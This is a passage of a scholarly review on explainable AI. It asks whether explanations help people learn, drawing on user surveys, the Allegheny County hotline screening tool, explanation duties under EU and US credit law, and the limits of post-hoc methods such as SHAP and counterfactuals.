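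A trainee who learns from the loan model could run into similar trouble. Its predictions probably follow some broad patterns, such as a higher risk of default for worse grades, but with many exceptions. If she explains each prediction to herself, she may settle on a rule about grades and keep applying it where it fails. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty cite this research and add that AI models may rely on accidental correlations, which people could then learn from the explanations. The danger of overgeneralizing is greater because people like simple, broad explanations, as Lombrozo reports in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), so they may find an explanation that leaves out the exceptions more satisfying than one that includes them.

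Explaining can also improve one kind of learning while impairing another. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who explained the solutions to riddles were better at solving similar new ones but remembered the originals less well. In another, people prompted to explain concepts understood them better but became worse at the procedure. These trade-offs are a good reason to name a learning goal in advance. An officer may understand the model's general tendencies but still be bad at spotting its unusual mistakes. If spotting them is her job, it would be odd to call that a success.

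### Producing an explanation and receiving one

In the experiments on robots, vehicles and donors, people had to produce their own explanations, but most XAI methods supply a finished one. In Bisra's meta-analysis, learners who had to explain had an advantage of 0.35 over learners who received corresponding explanations. This counts against the idea that self-explanation works only by adding information that the material left out, because supplying that information should then work just as well.

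But that figure comes from only six experiments, and other evidence is less favourable. Bisra mentions an earlier meta-analysis by Wittwer and Renkl, also of six studies, which found no difference between supplied explanations and self-explanation. In one experiment, supplied explanations led to better inferences. In another, the two were equally effective, but learners did better when they compared their own explanation with a supplied one. So producing an explanation often teaches more than receiving one, but not always.

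Receiving an explanation can change what people believe. Lombrozo describes an experiment by Bob Rehder about an invented species of ant. Participants who read that one of an ant's features caused a certain property expected that property in other ants with the feature, and almost ignored how similar the ants were in other ways. Lombrozo also reports that people take a car's colour more seriously as a cause of its fuel use if someone suggests that colour affects the driver's mood. The suggestion has this effect whether or not it is true.

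It is therefore safer to say that explanations transfer beliefs rather than knowledge. An unfaithful explanation of the loan model could teach an officer something false very effectively. Even a faithful one teaches her nothing if she doesn't read it, and Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty acknowledge that people often ignore AI explanations. Constructivism, one of the theories of learning they discuss, also fits awkwardly with the idea of transfer, because it holds that learners build knowledge from experience and don't simply receive it.

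Some XAI experiments may already depend on self-explanation without mentioning it. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review written for DARPA's XAI programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues warn that experimental procedures "tacitly impose on the user the burden of self-explanation". A participant who sees a row of scores still has to work out why the model might have produced them. If she learns something, her own effort may be much of the reason. Experiments could test this by adding a group that has to explain the model's outputs without seeing any scores.

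### Why papers seldom name learning

Counting the goals that papers state does not show why researchers leave a goal out. Several reasons are plausible, though some have better evidence than others.

The best-supported reason papers seldom mention learning is that common goals such as informativeness and understanding can include learning about the model, so researchers have little need for a separate term. But this shows only that the categories overlap. Someone who writes "understanding" may mean a lasting ability or brief clarity while the explanation is on the screen.

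There is also good evidence that reviewers take their lists of goals from earlier work, so an omission can spread from one survey to the next. This can explain why surveys omit learning as a goal, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of research on it, because the case-based reasoning researchers inherited a list that included learning and still did little about it.

Kawakami and colleagues suggest that researchers choose methods before purposes. They compare XAI with teaching, where instructors often focus on how to present material rather than on what students should be able to do afterwards. They write that XAI researchers still commonly propose a technique first and then find out whether it is useful to anyone. They give no figure for how common this is, but Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey is consistent with it, since far more of the papers surveyed claimed to evaluate faithfulness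 than included users. This is indirect evidence at best, because a researcher can have a clear purpose without running a user study.

Researchers may also avoid measuring learning because it takes more time and work. Participants can rate their trust or satisfaction in a few minutes at the end of a session, whereas a test of learning requires a measure of what they knew before and a later test without the explanation. Far more of the user studies in Nunes and Jannach's review collected opinions than measured learning, but it is conjecture that the extra work was the reason. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty mention two further difficulties. The contribution of an explanation is hard to isolate because so many things affect learning, and researchers may not have access to the real task. They also note that explanations which support learning don't necessarily satisfy people, so a team that selects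 explanations by user ratings could discard the ones that teach best.

The idea that funders and regulators steer researchers towards other goals is mostly conjecture too. DARPA's definition of XAI includes trust and effective management, but it lists understanding first. The DARPA-funded review by Mueller and colleagues traces the field back to expert systems and tutoring software and discusses research on learning at some length, so DARPA was funding work that took learning seriously. But the review justifies XAI mainly by the need of decision-makers to justify results to shareholders and regulators, and by the rights of people affected by automated decisions. A researcher looking for funding could reasonably conclude that those concerns were more urgent, but one review from one programme can't show that anyone did.

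### Objections to making learning the overall goal

The claim that learning is rarely a goal of XAI research has little support. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty cite four surveys for the range of goals in XAI, but they give no count of their own and don't say what would qualify as a learning goal. Counts by other reviewers support the claim if learning means learning to do the task, but support it much less if it means learning about the model or the world.

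A more serious objection is that some people want something other than learning. Suppose the loan model rejects an applicant because of an earlier default that belongs to someone else with the same name. She wants the bank to correct the mistake. Understanding the model perfectly will do her little good if the bank refuses, and if it agrees, she can forget the reason soon afterward and still have what she wanted. A defender of the learning view could reply that she has to find out about the mistake before she can challenge it. That is often true, but a lawyer could find it for her, and in either case the explanation succeeds only if the bank corrects the decision.

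Treating her as a learner might even make things worse, because an explanation that teaches her to submit a stronger application next time could draw attention away from whether the bank's rule was fair. Kawakami and colleagues see a related problem at the hotline, where the existing measure of good decisions is based on what the tool predicts, so training staff to do well on it would teach them to act like the tool. The researchers therefore want staff and other affected groups to help decide what anyone should learn. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't want to learn.

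The best reply may be to argue only that learning is an important goal for people who use a system repeatedly, which is easier to defend than making it the purpose of explanation in general. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty themselves call for "ruthless prioritization" of cases in which engaging with an explanation is worth the effort and can improve human skills. A trainee or a loan officer who uses the model every day is a good candidate, but an applicant who deals with the bank once usually isn't.

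The thesis that nearly every goal is a learning goal may be trivial. Almost any explanation that works changes what someone knows, if only for a moment. If that counts as learning, then checking a decision, complying with the law and persuading a customer all involve learning, and the term no longer distinguishes one goal from another. Requiring learning to last would make the term informative again, but it would also make the thesis less plausible, because an officer can successfully use an explanation to catch an error without retaining anything.

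Kawakami and colleagues could answer that they claim only that the reinterpretation is productive. Restating a goal can be useful even if the new description isn't the only correct one. "Increase trust in the loan model" doesn't tell a designer when to stop, and she could achieve it by making the interface more attractive. One of the objectives they wrote for hotline staff is to identify cases in which a model is more or less reliable, and a researcher can give staff a test of this that they could fail. The restatement considerably improves a vague goal such as trust, but it adds little to a goal that is already specific, such as correcting a wrongful rejection.

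Making learning the goal also weakens the case for some XAI methods. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty accept that explaining a system's algorithms may be unnecessary for learning. Depending on what the system is used for, it might be enough to tell people about the model's limitations or let them try different inputs and see how the output changes. A trainee officer might learn more from fifty past applications and their outcomes than from any explanation of how the model scored them.

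## Surveys and interviews on what people want from explanations

A researcher who writes "transparency" in a paper may want people to learn something, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. Researchers have asked people who build explanations, company staff and ordinary users what they want from explanations. Learning comes up more often in their answers than in papers, especially among people who already want to get better at the task the system performs. But the answers also depend on which options people were given and what they saw before answering.

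### What practitioners say their explanations are for

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, nine of whom used only readable models. Their main results cover the other 34, who had used post-hoc methods. Of these, 24 worked in academia and six in industry, and almost half had at least six years' experience in machine learning. Respondents described a recent project and answered questions about it, choosing as many answers as they liked.

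| Question | Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the explanations | Understanding patterns in datasets | 58.8% |
| | Enhancing trust | 58.8% |
| | Debugging and improving the model | 52.9% |
| | Complying with regulations | 8.8% |
| Reason for choosing the method | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| | Popular | 47.1% |
| | Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% |
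| | User-friendly interface | 23.5% |
| Check on correctness | Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| | Sanity checks suited to the problem | 38.2% |
| | Quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| | User study | 11.8% |
| | None, but the explanations matched expectations | 14.7% |
| | None, and unsure whether they were correct | 8.8% |

Twenty respondents cited understanding patterns in data, the same number as cited trust. Learning about the world therefore looks much more popular here than in Langer and colleagues' list, where trust was far ahead of scientific insight. But understanding patterns in data doesn't always mean learning about the world. An engineer who finds duplicate applications in the loan data has understood a pattern without learning anything about why people default.

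None of the four goals was to help the explainee get better at the task. Someone who had built a tool for training loan officers would have had to pick another goal, perhaps trust. The survey therefore can't show whether practitioners value this kind of learning.

Only three respondents chose compliance, although papers mention that goal quite often. Academics rarely have to satisfy a regulator, so a sample with more people from banks might well produce a different result. The 34 respondents were probably not a random sample, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Even with a random sample of that size, the 58.8% figure would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

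Srinivas (2026), a member of the team, writes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that they ran the survey to check whether successful applications in industry or applied research were going unnoticed. Only six respondents were from industry, which is too few to settle that. Of the 34 respondents, 26 said that explanations had helped significantly or moderately with their goals, but 15 had not known how to check an explanation's quality, so at least seven reported both. Srinivas concludes that whatever value researchers get from explanations, they get it in an ad hoc way and cannot quantify it. If they can't tell whether an explanation is correct, it is hard to see how they could be sure that it taught them something about the data.

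The most common check on correctness is to compare an explanation with expert knowledge. This is a reasonable way to look for bugs, but an explanation that revealed something experts didn't know would fail the check even if it were true.

### Who used explanations inside organisations

Company staff described a similar habit several years earlier. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. They found that organisations generally treated experts' judgement as correct, and that many tried to keep explanations close to it.

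About 20 of the interviewees were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped to find out why a model did badly on some inputs, notice when new data drifted from the training data, give customers reasons for decisions, and get models through internal audits. Regulation mattered more to them than to the respondents in the 2026 survey, because financial organisations had to audit every model they deployed. None of these needs involved getting better at a task without the model, which is unsurprising, since their job was to build models.

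The other 30 or so interviewees discussed how their organisations already used explanations. Engineers mostly used them to check models before release. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments, five for engineers and the others for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. Organisations seldom showed explanations to the people affected by the decisions, partly because the explanations could reflect accidental correlations, take too long to compute or reveal private information. One research scientist recalled that senior staff had promoted explainability heavily but that it sometimes became a formality.

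Audiences may have broadened since then. In the 2026 survey, half of the 34 respondents had made explanations for experts outside machine learning, and 29% had made them for non-experts. But the respondents were mostly academics describing research projects, so the figures don't show that audiences have broadened at companies.

### What users say they would learn

Users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, gave a very different answer. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of them for about an hour each. Fourteen said they would use explanations to get better at identifying birds, and seven said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Four wanted to learn how to give it better photos or recordings, and three, all of whom knew a lot about AI, wanted to send its developers more useful feedback.

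This reverses the order in papers, where trust comes well ahead of education. But participants expressed the wish to learn while looking at mock-ups of explanations. Before seeing any, they had mostly asked for information that would help them use the app, such as how confident it was, where it tended to fail and which part of a recording contained a particular bird. The mock-ups could easily have prompted the wish to learn, because some pointed out the bird's features much as a field guide does. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so the mock-ups did not show how it works, and the study couldn't test whether anyone would learn from genuine explanations.

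Kim and colleagues also suspect that the finding depends on Merlin being better at its task than most of its users. People have less reason to learn from a system that does something they find easy, such as recognising faces. By the same reasoning, a trainee loan officer would want to learn from the loan model only if she thought it judged applications better than she did.

In a questionnaire, most participants were curious about every aspect of the AI that they didn't already know about, including its training data, its accuracy and its reasons for particular identifications. But when interviewers asked about effort, half of them said they would not have gone far out of their way to find out, and one did not want to "ruin the mystique". Those willing to do more mostly worked with AI or were unusually keen on birds. Participants' wish to learn from explanations is probably also weaker than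 it appears, since saying yes to a mock-up takes no effort.

*EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) took 11 goals for explanations from earlier work, including "learn from AI", and presented them through illustrated stories to 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no technical knowledge of AI. The stories were about selling a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car, and using a bird-recognition tool to prepare for a biology exam. Learning was a goal only in the exam story, where the question was whether the tool would improve the participant's learning. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they wanted to learn from the diabetes tool, so the study isn't evidence that they didn't want to.

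Participants felt that a bird's picture and name were not enough to learn from. One wanted a mind map that grouped birds by a feature, another wanted to know how to tell a bird from similar ones, and a third wanted the tool to record wrong guesses and show progress. The last request is closer to what tutoring software does than to what SHAP or a counterfactual can provide.

Across the four stories, Jin and colleagues found that people looked at explanations for two broad reasons: to check the prediction and to improve their own situation or abilities. People usually cared about improvement only once they trusted the system, and some saw no need for an explanation when a prediction matched their expectations. One participant would not have looked into the reasons for a diabetes prediction they trusted, but would have wanted to know how to reduce the risk. People who wanted to improve something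 tended to interpret attribution scores causally. One planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym because body weight had a higher score than exercise. These participants were trying to learn about the world from a description of a model, and may have learned something false.

Participants also put together explanations from cards showing different formats, and in 231 of 279 responses they thought the result would serve the goal. But people are not always good judges of this. One participant said that a comparison of two similar birds would help them remember how the birds differed, but also that it would make them remember the wrong thing. Finding out which was true would take a later test.

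### The child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the Allegheny County hotline, a call screener gathers information and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses hundreds of items from administrative records to produce a score from 1 (low risk) to 20 (high risk). The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, a supervisor who doesn't want an investigation must go through an override process.

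For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool.

Staff remembered some basic training in how to run the tool and view the score, but most knew very little about how it worked, and one screener asked an interviewer which features it used. The screen showed only a number or a message that the score made the decision mandatory. The county had published documentation online, but staff were given little information on purpose, because the people running the tool worried that staff who understood it too well might manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

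Staff found ways to learn about the tool anyway. Screeners would guess a score before running the tool, then check how close they were, which is a kind of forward simulation with feedback, although nobody had designed it as training. Some ran the tool with and without a particular family member and compared the scores, making rough counterfactual explanations. Others discussed puzzling scores with colleagues. Much of this was incidental learning, which happens without instruction as a by-product of doing a task. Because staff were already putting effort into it, this learning is better evidence that they wanted to understand the model than an answer in an interview would be. Their guesses were often accurate, but the scores still regularly surprised them.

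Screeners could guess the score correctly and still not know what to do with it. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The screeners were concerned with immediate safety. Kawakami and colleagues report that the designers intended this difference, so that the tool's predictions and the screeners' judgments would complement each other.

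The county's own description could add to the confusion. On its public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County DHS describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. That sounds closer to what screeners want to know, but the score predicts court-ordered removal, and even a perfectly faithful explanation would only explain that prediction. A child can come to harm without a court ordering removal, and removal also depends on what the agency and the court decide.

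Two cases from the fieldwork show where an explanation might have helped. In one, a high score seemed to come mainly from including the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The screener knew this, and staff overrode the score. An explanation that named the father's records would have made it easier to see what to discount. In the other, the score was low, but staff investigated because of worrying allegations about a visiting relative. The tool had no information about the visit, so a list of the factors behind the score would not have mentioned it. The screener would have needed to know what kinds of information the tool lacks, which people can learn once and apply to every call.

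The tool may have improved some outcomes even though the staff using it understood it poorly. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that introducing the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in its success. The screeners do want to understand the tool, but interviews can't show whether understanding it better would improve their decisions.

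## What laws require an explanation to do

Only 8.8% of the practitioners in the 2026 survey named complying with regulations as a goal of their explanations, but compliance is easier to define than most goals because statutes and judgments set out what it requires. They are fairly clear about who owes an explanation, to whom and when, but vaguer about what counts as a sufficient explanation. The table lists the main duties in the European Union and the United States that are relevant to a bank using the loan model. EU law calls the company that develops an AI system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer, so a bank that builds its own model is both.

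| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | About what | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Company in charge of the data | Person the data describes | Logic and consequences of automated decisions | Around the time it obtains the data | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Same | Same | Same | On request | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | How to interpret and use the output | With the system | From 2 December 2027 for credit |
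| AI Act, Article 14 | Mainly the provider | Staff who oversee the system | Its capacities and limits | Throughout use | From 2 December 2027 for credit |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | On request | Since 2 August 2026, but its effect is uncertain |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Provider and deployer | Their own staff | AI literacy | Continuously | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
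| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | Refused applicant | Specific reasons for the refusal | Within 30 days of a completed application | In force |

### Meaningful information under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

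The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, part of its preamble. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that recitals are less binding than articles, and that scholars had long disagreed about whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since confirmed that it does, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

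The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, citing trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and had sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. It provided nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that this information was enough.

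CK sued again, and the Austrian court asked an expert what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account.

The CJEU held that the company must explain to CK "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a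 counterfactual explanation. The company also had to explain why the actual assessment differed from the result it had given CK.

A company that considers some of this information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

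According to the judgment, the right's main purpose is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. CK therefore has to understand the reasons well enough to dispute them, but she doesn't have to remember them afterwards. The right to check one's data is separate. An applicant whose file contains someone else's default could find the mistake by asking for her data, even if the bank never explained the model.

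These rights apply only to solely automated decisions. If a loan officer makes a real decision about each application and only consults the model, the bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply. The GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

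### Explanation duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III defines one group of these systems by listing their uses, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. Bordt and colleagues read the draft of this article as requiring transparency, but not necessarily an explanation in the computer scientist's sense. The final article keeps the same basic requirement, so their reading is still plausible. If it is correct, a provider could comply by supplying good documentation without SHAP scores.

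Article 86 creates an individual right to an explanation. *The explanation dialogues* notes that the early draft did not directly mention one, and that European consumer organisations campaigned to have it added. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* page, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of most Annex III systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

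This right extends to decisions made by a loan officer who consults the model, so it could fill the gap in the GDPR. But it applies only if other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. AlgoSoc argues in a commentary that this condition and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit the right's practical effect. The right probably adds most to existing law where a person and a model share the decision.

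In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's requirements. Articles 13 and 14 now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date did not change. Article 86 therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave consumers before the change.

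It is still unclear how far a refused applicant can rely on Article 86. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that no credit model is high-risk until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use before that date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption could keep an older loan model outside Article 86 for years. Until a court settles these questions, applicants have a stronger case under the GDPR.

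### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets its detailed rules. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. This duty is decades older than current XAI research and applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

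The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In the first, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a lender could not excuse itself by saying that its model was too opaque for it to identify the reasons, or simply tell applicants that they had failed to meet its proprietary standards. In the second, the CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders using AI could not choose reasons from a sample checklist when those reasons were not accurate or specific.

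The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. The duty remains because it comes from the act and the regulation, but lenders and applicants no longer have an official interpretation that applies it to complex models.

### What the bank must tell a refused applicant

In the earlier example, the applicant's E grade and the large size of her loan relative to her income raised her predicted probability of default from 0.20 to 0.60. The bank refuses her because 0.60 is above the model's threshold of 0.362.

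Under US law, the bank could tell her that the loan was too large for her income. "Your grade was E" would probably not be specific enough, because the grade is the lender's own rating and citing it is much like citing the lender's internal standards. The bank would have to find out what lowered the grade, perhaps missed payments or a short credit history. SHAP can't show what lowered it, because the loan model receives the grade already calculated.

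The SHAP scores also divide up the whole rise in probability from 0.20 to 0.60, whereas the applicant wants to know why it crossed 0.362, the threshold for refusal. The grade alone would have raised the probability to 0.35, and the loan's share of income alone to 0.30. The scores rank the grade first, but changing either factor to a typical value would have reversed the decision.

The bank could make this clearer with a counterfactual, by telling her that the model would have predicted repayment if the loan had been a typical share of her income. That seems close to what the CJEU thought an Austrian court could accept. But this counterfactual omits the grade, which was just as necessary for the refusal, so it might not satisfy the US duty to give the principal reasons.

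Neither type of explanation would fully satisfy Article 86, because neither describes the system's role in the procedure. The applicant would also need to know whether a loan officer reviewed the prediction and could have overruled it. If the model predicted that she would repay but the officer refused her for other reasons, the SHAP scores would explain the prediction, not the refusal.

SHAP can still help the bank identify possible reasons. The bank would then have to check them by rerunning the model, find out what determined inputs such as the grade, and write the result in words the applicant can understand.

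### Where the law requires something close to learning

The duties owed to applicants mostly concern a single decision. Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring learning, because it concerns the people who oversee a system over time. The provider must design a high-risk system so that these people can properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, override it, and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much.

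A loan officer, for example, would need to know which applications the model tends to misjudge, and to remember this when the next one arrives. An explanation of one prediction would help little with that. Allegheny County deliberately gave its hotline staff little information about the risk score, which would be hard to reconcile with such a requirement. But Article 14 requires the provider only to make understanding possible, and it doesn't specify how to test whether the overseer understands.

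The duty in Article 4 is broader, because it covers all AI systems, but it has become weaker. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures that support its development, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union cited the burden of compliance, especially on smaller companies, as a reason for the change. A bank could now comply by offering a reasonable course, even if some of its loan officers learned little from it.

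These articles show that lawmakers think staff should understand AI systems. But the articles don't set a learning goal, because they don't specify what a person should be able to do afterwards. They also concern only understanding AI systems, so they wouldn't require a bank to teach a trainee to judge applications without the model.

### When the explaining party is an opponent

A bank and a refused applicant often want different things from an explanation. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial setting, in contrast to cooperative settings such as debugging, where everyone wants to find out what the model is doing. They argue that post-hoc explanations are poorly suited to adversarial settings because a company can choose among many plausible explanations without lying.

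The first choice is which method to use. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one prediction of a person's income, which a model made from twelve inputs. SHAP gave considerable weight to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave most weight to capital gains. The researchers acknowledge that the methods measure different things and so needn't agree, but they regard this as part of the problem, since nobody has established which of these things an explanation should measure.

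Companies can similarly choose among counterfactuals. On a German dataset for predicting credit risk from 20 inputs, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A bank could pick one about the size of the loan and avoid mentioning an input that might raise suspicions of discrimination.

SHAP scores also depend on the choice of model. In a test on medical data, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, made the same prediction for 94% of patients, but their SHAP scores could differ considerably even when the predictions matched. In another test, SHAP scores for a model that was 96% accurate were hard to distinguish from those for a similar model trained on random labels. The scores also depend on which people are used for comparison. In a constructed example with two population groups, comparing a person with their own group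 instead of everyone shifted nearly all the importance from one input to another.

These demonstrations show that a bank could easily select its explanations in this way, and that a regulator who saw only the chosen explanation would struggle to detect the selection. They use small public datasets and few cases, and they don't show that any bank has done this.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that regulators should test the model directly. An examiner can check that an explanation matches the model only if she can submit applications and see the results, and with that access she can look for discrimination herself, without the bank's explanations. This argument is persuasive for a regulator examining thousands of decisions, but applicants usually can't query the model, and a test showing that it treats groups equally wouldn't tell them why it rejected them.

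*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) repeats a related criticism, made in a 2017 article by Edwards and Veale, that the law does not require explanations to be faithful. The criticism is weaker now because the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and authorities can inspect information that a company calls secret. This makes it riskier for the bank to invent an explanation, but does less to stop it from choosing the most convenient of several true ones.

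Lawmakers could limit that choice by specifying the method and the comparison group in advance. Bordt and colleagues would reply that no method is uniquely correct, which is probably true, but even a somewhat arbitrary rule can prevent a bank from picking a method after seeing the results of each. The official commentary on Regulation B already suggests two ways to select reasons from a credit score. A lender can compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The commentary doesn't require either, so the lender keeps some discretion.

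Even a fixed method may not reveal much about a complex model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the 2022 critique, examines this mathematically. Suppose an examiner knows only that a model f belongs to some family of functions. After seeing its prediction for an applicant x, she can rule out every function g for which g(x) differs from f(x). After seeing the explanation, she can also rule out functions that would have produced a different one. The explanation is informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity than before, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

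By this standard, a counterfactual is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, roughly one whose output changes smoothly. Even if the bank tells an applicant that it would have approved a loan of 7,000, the model might still reject one of 6,900. SHAP scores are also uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative under stricter assumptions about the model, such as a limit on how quickly the function's output can change or how deep the tree can be.

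Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local explanations could satisfy Article 86. The mathematics alone doesn't establish this, because it concerns what an examiner can infer about the whole model, and an applicant may need something else. The applicant has still learned that a loan of 7,000 would have been approved, which may be all she wanted to know.

As a remedy, they suggest explaining a whole region of cases instead of a single point. The bank could state that, with everything else unchanged, the model would approve any loan up to 7,000. This would be more useful to the applicant, and an examiner with access to the model could test it by submitting smaller loans.

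## Formal analysis and case reports on causal inference and knowledge discovery

Causal inference and knowledge discovery use explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the world. If a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved a loan of 7,000, she needs this to be true of the bank's model. An economist who wants to know why people default needs an explanation that is also true of borrowers. Few papers state causality as a goal, but anyone who treats an explanation as evidence about the world needs the explanation to match the model (faithfulness) and the model to match the data, including data from outside its training set. A causal conclusion also requires that the pattern in the data come from the proposed cause and not from something else that would produce the same pattern.

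### From an explanation to a pattern in the data

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish auditing a model from using it for scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model and compares it with known facts or standards, while a scientist trusts it and tries to learn from it. They recommend several rounds of auditing before anyone draws scientific conclusions, and they think many disputes about explanation methods arise because researchers don't specify whether they are auditing or making inferences.

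Their main example is the question of how students' grades in Portuguese relate to their grades in mathematics, both out of 20, using records from Portuguese schools. One can read the answer directly from a linear model with one input. Each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 more points in mathematics, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes predicts better, reducing the average squared error on new students from 16.0 to 8.9. But nobody can read the answer from its internal weights, because they don't correspond to anything about the students.

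Freiesleben and colleagues recover the answer from the network's predictions instead. For each Portuguese grade, they average the network's predictions over the students with that grade. This estimates E[Y | X], the expected mathematics grade Y given the Portuguese grade X. In this estimate, the two grades are strongly related only when the Portuguese grade is between about 8 and 17. Few students have grades outside that range, and the confidence intervals there are so wide that the true relationship could be quite different.

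A faithful explanation of a model can still be unsuitable for learning about the world. SHAP and LIME often run the model on altered inputs, some of which would never occur, such as a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. An auditor might want to know what the model predicts for such a person, but an economist studying real borrowers learns nothing about them from that prediction. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend methods that use only realistic combinations of inputs.

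If the model fits the data badly, a faithful explanation mostly describes the model's mistakes. In the grades example, most of the uncertainty came from the model, and much less from the limited number of students used to calculate the averages. Researchers can estimate the model's uncertainty by training it repeatedly on different samples. But the resulting intervals are valid only if the training method gets the relationship right on average, and researchers can't test whether it does. Even a good model can make large prediction errors, because the recorded inputs may not contain enough information to predict the outcome.

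### A confounding example

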